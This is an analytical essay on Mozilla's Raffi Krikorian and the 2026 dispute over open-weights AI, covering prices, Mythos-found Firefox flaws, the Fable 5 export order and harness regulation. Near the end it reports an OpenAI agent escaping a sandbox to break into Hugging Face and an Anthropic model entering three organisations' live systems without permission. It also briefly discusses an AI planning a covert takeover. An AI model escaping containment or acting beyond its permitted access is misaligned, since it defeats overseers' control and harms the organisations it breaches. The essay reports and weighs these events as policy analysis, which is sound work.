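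A separate estimate, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier but was nine points behind Fable 5 on an index of difficult tests. By 1 September, Mozilla had an open model within two points of Fable 5 on a slightly later version of the index. Another closed release could widen the gap again just as quickly.

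### Usage, revenue and price

Mozilla said at the report's launch that open models power about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. It took this as a sign that the value isn't going back to the people who make open models. The one-third figure is open models' share of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in late 2025, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and anyone running a model on their own computer. The 4 per cent figure is from May to September 2025, when open models' share was only about a fifth.

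Closed models cost nearly six times as much per request as open models for broadly similar quality. If open models handle a fifth of requests at a price of 1, and closed models handle the rest at a price of 6, open models earn 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 6) = 4 per cent of the revenue. The gap between their share of requests and their share of revenue comes entirely from their lower prices. Those prices save customers money but leave less for training the next open model, which is a real problem for a strategy that depends on other companies continuing to release open models.

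Mozilla and Krikorian have described the price advantage in several ways, and the figures measure different things.

| Claim | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About a sixth of the cost | Open and closed models of similar quality, per request on OpenRouter |
| 50 times cheaper | GPT-4-level performance three years ago ($20 per million tokens) and in mid-2026 ($0.40) |
| 60% of the price | The best open model and the top-scoring closed one, September 2026 |
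| 30% of the price | An open model and Fable 5, which scored two points higher |

Krikorian told Artifacts that open models are on average "around 50 times cheaper" than closed ones, but the 50-fold figure is a fall in price over three years, not the current price difference between open and closed models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also conflates the figures, giving a fall of between six- and fifty-fold. The last two rows are the most useful for someone choosing between top models now.

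Even comparisons of list prices can mislead, because many customers don't pay them. One of Krikorian's engineers calculated that the use covered by a $200 Claude Code subscription would cost about $6,000 at Anthropic's pay-per-use rates. An open model at 30 per cent of those rates would cost $1,800, nine times the subscription price. Krikorian expects subscriptions to become more expensive once the AI companies go public, as Uber's fares did. Open models can become more expensive too. In August DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old rate, but its customers can take the weights to another host or run them on their own machines. Pinterest reportedly saved about $10 million in a quarter by switching to open models, though Krikorian points out that it has excellent engineers and most businesses don't.

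### What open weights reveal

Most of these open models are not open source in the strict sense. Mozilla checked 16 notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that full openness is possible by releasing a model's weights, data and training code. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman describes openness as a gradient, where a system can have open weights but closed data.

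The missing data weakens Krikorian's claim that people can trust open AI because they can inspect it. Another weakness is that a model's weights are only one part of a chatbot, whereas Firefox's source code covers the whole browser. Krikorian often cites a study from Princeton and the University of Washington in which chatbots tended to recommend sponsored products. A reader of the Artifacts interview replied that a sponsored link "almost never lives in the weights". It usually comes from the operator's standing instructions to the model, or from the software that searches for and ranks products, and neither is published with the weights.

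The reader is right about inspection, because downloading the open model behind a shop's assistant reveals nothing about which boilers the shop is paid to promote. The objection is weaker against Krikorian's other demand, that people should be able to run the AI themselves. The plumber who uses her own harness writes the instructions, so no shop can slip in a preference for one manufacturer. But if her agent looks up boilers through a commercial search service, that service still determines what the agent reads first. She therefore needs some control over the harness and the search as well as the model, as Krikorian's own argument about harnesses implies.

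O'Reilly calls open weights "just table stakes" for much the same reason. He also relays the developer Drew Breunig's point that AI labs are moving more of a model's behaviour out of instructions that users can edit and into the weights. This makes open weights more valuable because they at least let someone retrain that behaviour, even though nobody can spot a bias by reading billions of numbers as they could by reading ordinary code.

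Running everything yourself also has risks. Krikorian, who used to work in politics, told CXOTalk that many of the e-mail hacks there happened because people ran their own servers instead of using the big platforms' better-protected ones. A small business that hosts its own agent would likewise have to protect its customers' records and passwords itself.

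## Krikorian in the dispute over open models and safety

### Mythos and the Firefox bugs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in important software for decades. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave access to more than 50 large organisations, with $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The Firefox team also had early access.

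Bobby Holley, Firefox's CTO, reported the results in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier Anthropic model had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150, any one of which would have been an emergency in 2025.

Holley still thinks this is good news for defenders. A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Automated tools used to miss flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, and finding just one was worth months of an expert's time to an attacker. If a model finds everything an expert can, defenders can find the same flaws without months of expert work, and a program has a finite number of them. Holley's one reservation is that AI may write code too complicated for people to follow, and bugs could then multiply as fast as anyone finds them.

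Krikorian was gloomier in *It's the End of the Internet as We Know It*, his New York Times essay of 15 April 2026. He argued that the internet had stayed fairly safe because few people could write software and few could find the flaws in it. AI has ended the first limit and is ending the second. A shop owner can now describe the stock system she wants and have AI write it, often with nobody checking its security. She is as exposed as the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a free program behind much online video. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that other tools had checked five million times without catching it.

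He wanted AI companies to give such volunteers their strongest models, and he wanted companies that build on free software to help pay for its upkeep. He added that coding tools should write secure code by default.

Figures that Krikorian cited in June support his worry about upkeep. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws, about 6 per cent, had been patched. Those patches could cover at most 97 projects, so at least 184 had fixed nothing. Firefox, with paid engineers working around the clock, fixed nearly three times as many flaws in one release as all those projects combined. Some of the reports were probably too recent for anyone to have dealt with them, and Krikorian says most of the flaws are not working exploits. Even so, there are clearly too few people to sort and repair flaws. Anthropic's $100 million in credits helps large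 organisations find more of them. Anthropic also committed $4 million to open-source security groups, which Krikorian says is more than anyone else in the industry has given.

### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

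The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That standard is too vague for other companies to test their own models against.

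Krikorian had replied within days of the order, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece for the AI news site Transformer. He accepted that the models' abilities were real and that officials might have had grounds for alarm. He objected that a letter sent at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon could shut down a system that millions of people relied on. He asked that any such shutdown first require a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. He also noted that the administration had told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order.

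This is the strongest part of his case, because it holds whether or not the models were dangerous. A reader made much the same point in a comment on the essay, and warned Krikorian against implying that a bad process settled whether the models were dangerous. Krikorian overstates one detail when he writes that Anthropic's account and that of the White House adviser David Sacks could not both be true. Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, one that other public models shared, and Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Both could be true, because a company might well refuse to fix something it considered trivial.

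His second argument is that the order was futile because similar abilities already existed elsewhere. In a multi-step cyber-attack simulation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three. Around the time of the ban, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released strong models that anyone could download, though Krikorian concedes that this doesn't prove they match Mythos. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, also said comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

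That claim may conflate two skills. A weaker model can often spot a flaw when shown the relevant few lines of code. Searching a whole codebase unaided, with few false alarms, is much harder, and that skill made Mythos so useful to defenders. The British test is better evidence than a demonstration on a snippet, since the models had to carry an attack through several stages. But ten tries are too few to show that two models are equal, and attacking a simulated network is a different task from searching source code.

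Krikorian concluded that the model itself had never needed governing, only the switch that could turn it off. This works only for models with such a switch. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can turn it off, so any threshold would have to apply before release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a defence of powerful open models, suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented decision before release. Krikorian called the White House's voluntary pre-release reviews a step in the right direction, but did not say what should happen if a review found an open model too dangerous.

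### Attackers and defenders

Krikorian also wrote in Transformer that openness "has consistently favored defenders" because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. Two months earlier he had written that unpaid volunteers with no security team defend much of the internet. Both descriptions fit some defenders, but the 6 per cent patch rate suggests that the second fits most of the projects in Anthropic's count.

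The Firefox repairs also complicate the case for openness. Mozilla had time to make them because Anthropic had kept Mythos from almost everyone else. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started searching for vulnerabilities the same day. The repairs do support early access for defenders. Krikorian made a similar argument to Hendrix in June, when he asked for wider access for "the right people under the right measures", though someone would still have to decide who those people are.

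Suppose security researchers use a company's closed model to find a critical flaw in software that many websites use, and its developers publish a fix before anyone attacks. Krikorian could fairly count that as a win for defenders. It would support giving defenders strong AI, but it would be little evidence for letting everyone download it, because the model's owner decides who gets access.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, and each site then has to install it. A large company may have staff who can do that overnight, but the shop owner in Krikorian's essay does not.

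### The July letter and the alliance

In a late July Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*, Krikorian turned from the order itself to what buyers should learn from it. He divides the market in two. At the frontier, where American companies lead, he thinks buying AI on the owner's terms is "a fine way to buy excellence". For everyday work such as routine coding, he calls this "wildly inappropriate" because that work is becoming infrastructure. In a summary on his website, *AI Shouldn't Require a Permission Slip*, he puts the everyday share at ninety per cent. He also writes there of "one day in June", which understates his case because the models were off for nearly three weeks.

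This is sensible buying advice, but it works less well as a safety rule because the frontier keeps moving. Mozilla estimates that open models run about four months behind closed ones. If officials restricted a model in June for its hacking ability, people might be able to download something similar by the autumn. It would then count as everyday AI, and nothing in Krikorian's argument would justify treating it differently from a model that drafts e-mails.

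On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter warning Washington not to restrict open models too heavily. Krikorian counted 35 companies behind it, including Microsoft and Palantir, and more than a hundred eventually signed. Mozilla signed because it agrees with the letter's claim that openness may be one of the main routes to safe AI, although it disagrees with several other signatories on much else. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open-weights models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". In his September introduction to Mozilla's report on open-source AI, Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

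The Open Secure AI Alliance, led by Nvidia, followed the letter. Its members, including Mozilla, plan to share open security tools. The immediate cause was an incident at OpenAI, where an agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Krikorian told Artifacts that banning open models would not stop criminals and would only push everyone else to ignore the models until something went wrong. He would rather people build guardrails and detection tools together, and he gave Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library as an example.

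Detection tools can help against attackers. Guardrails help a company keep its own chatbot from giving harmful answers, but a criminal who runs his own copy of a model can leave them out.

### Recalling a model

The main objection to open weights is that after release, nobody can monitor how people use them or take them back. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian responded in Tech Policy Press with *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), arguing that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and many of the strongest come from labs outside the US government's reach.

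Some people who misuse AI are customers, though. In threat reports published since 2024, OpenAI has described banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The operators had used its models to write and translate posts and comments, and in one Iranian case to write articles for websites posing as news outlets. They could have downloaded an open model, but they used a service run by an American company that could catch them.

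The bans came after some of the material had been published, and the operators could continue with a downloaded model. Krikorian is therefore right that a ban won't stop a determined government. But he answers only Amodei's point about recall, not his point about monitoring. OpenAI could see what its customers asked for, connect the accounts and tell the public how the campaigns worked. If the operators had run an open model on their own machines, investigators would have had only the published posts and articles as evidence.

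The AI Frontiers article concedes more than Krikorian does. It accepts that closed companies' controls measurably reduce some risks, and that people can strip the safety training from an open model, sometimes very easily. It replies that harm can also be stopped outside the model, since banks can block payments and laboratories can control dangerous materials. That is a good reason not to rely on recall alone. But the article also argued, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is no longer true of hacking after Mythos.

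People can already use open models to produce images of child sexual abuse. Krikorian told Hendrix that lawyers raise this whenever he makes the case for open weights, and he called it a "gray zone" still to be worked through. A company can close the account of a customer who tries to make such images, but if the person uses a downloaded model, the police have to find them.

Krikorian also thinks it is significant that the loudest safety arguments came when models had become cheap and competition was moving to the software around them. He says this reflects incentives and isn't evidence of a conspiracy. But the timing doesn't fit Amodei, who made his argument three years earlier, when models were far more expensive. The same suspicion would also apply to the letter's signatories, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Mozilla hopes to sell tools for them, so it is better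 to judge the arguments on their merits.

### Harnesses as a target for regulation

As an alternative to rules on weights, Krikorian wants lawmakers to pay more attention to the harness. He argues that two developers could take the same open model and, by using different harnesses, one could build a nurse's advice line and the other a telephone scam. He was more careful when speaking to Hendrix than in the essay, adding that he was "not saying ignore the model". He also suggested that some of Mythos's skill might come from a harness that let it run for a very long time.

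Rules for harnesses would suit the advice line well because a regulator could identify and locate its operator, and could require the operator to keep logs or have a nurse check certain answers. Such rules might also settle who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Krikorian gave Hendrix the example of HumanAPI, a service through which an AI can ask a person to do a physical task, such as picking up a package or going to a protest. If the request was improper, someone would need records to work out who was to blame.

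Rules for harnesses would have more trouble stopping the scam. Krikorian says a small company can write a harness cheaply. That means a criminal can write one too, and will not register it. Krikorian objects that recall binds only a lab's own customers, but rules for harnesses would also bind only businesses willing to follow them. They would be useful consumer protection but would do little about dangerous open models.

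In the essay, Krikorian recommends four habits to developers: use open harnesses, keep the agent's memory in a portable format, have a second model ready, and avoid depending on one region's open models. These habits protect a business from its supplier, but they don't protect anyone from what the business does with its AI. The essay contains no draft rule for governments.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

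Krikorian writes mainly about attacks on software and who controls access to AI, and much less about AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with AI leaders at Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter warning of that danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that open models are harder to safeguard because people can adapt them in private. Krikorian's New York Times, Transformer and Tech Policy Press essays do not discuss biological weapons, and his main argument does not apply to them because engineers can fix a browser in days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and make.

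The blogger Scott Alexander considers the risks one at a time in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He is neutral on open weights. He doubts they can last, but thinks people who want to own their AI have a point and should get the chance to try. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments to respond long before the internet collapses. He thinks a small biological attack would probably also prompt a ban in time, because most past attempts by people outside governments killed nobody, and AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Alexander admits that attempts are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack before a large one.

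His argument has another weakness, which is the one Amodei pointed out. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but people would keep the copies they already had. Waiting for a warning is safer with a closed model because its owner can still withdraw it.

Alexander treats an AI takeover differently, because an AI planning one would try to give no warning. He still doesn't see open weights as the main threat. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give well-behaved closed systems time to help people prepare for dangerous open ones. But someone would first have to learn how to make closed systems reliably well behaved, and he says nobody knows how yet.

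In Krikorian's interview with CXOTalk, "loss of control" means a customer's loss of control over a supplier that changes its model or its prices. He comes closest to the safety meaning, people losing control of an AI system, when he talks to Artifacts about the Hugging Face break-in. He called a moment like it "inevitable" and said the internet needed better ways to identify agents and limit what they may do. Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models had got into the live systems of three organisations without permission. Limits on agents are worth having, but they help only if they can hold an agent that is trying to get out. OpenAI's agent in the Hugging Face case had escaped from an environment meant to contain it. Both companies could at least switch off their own models, but nobody could switch off every copy of a downloaded one.
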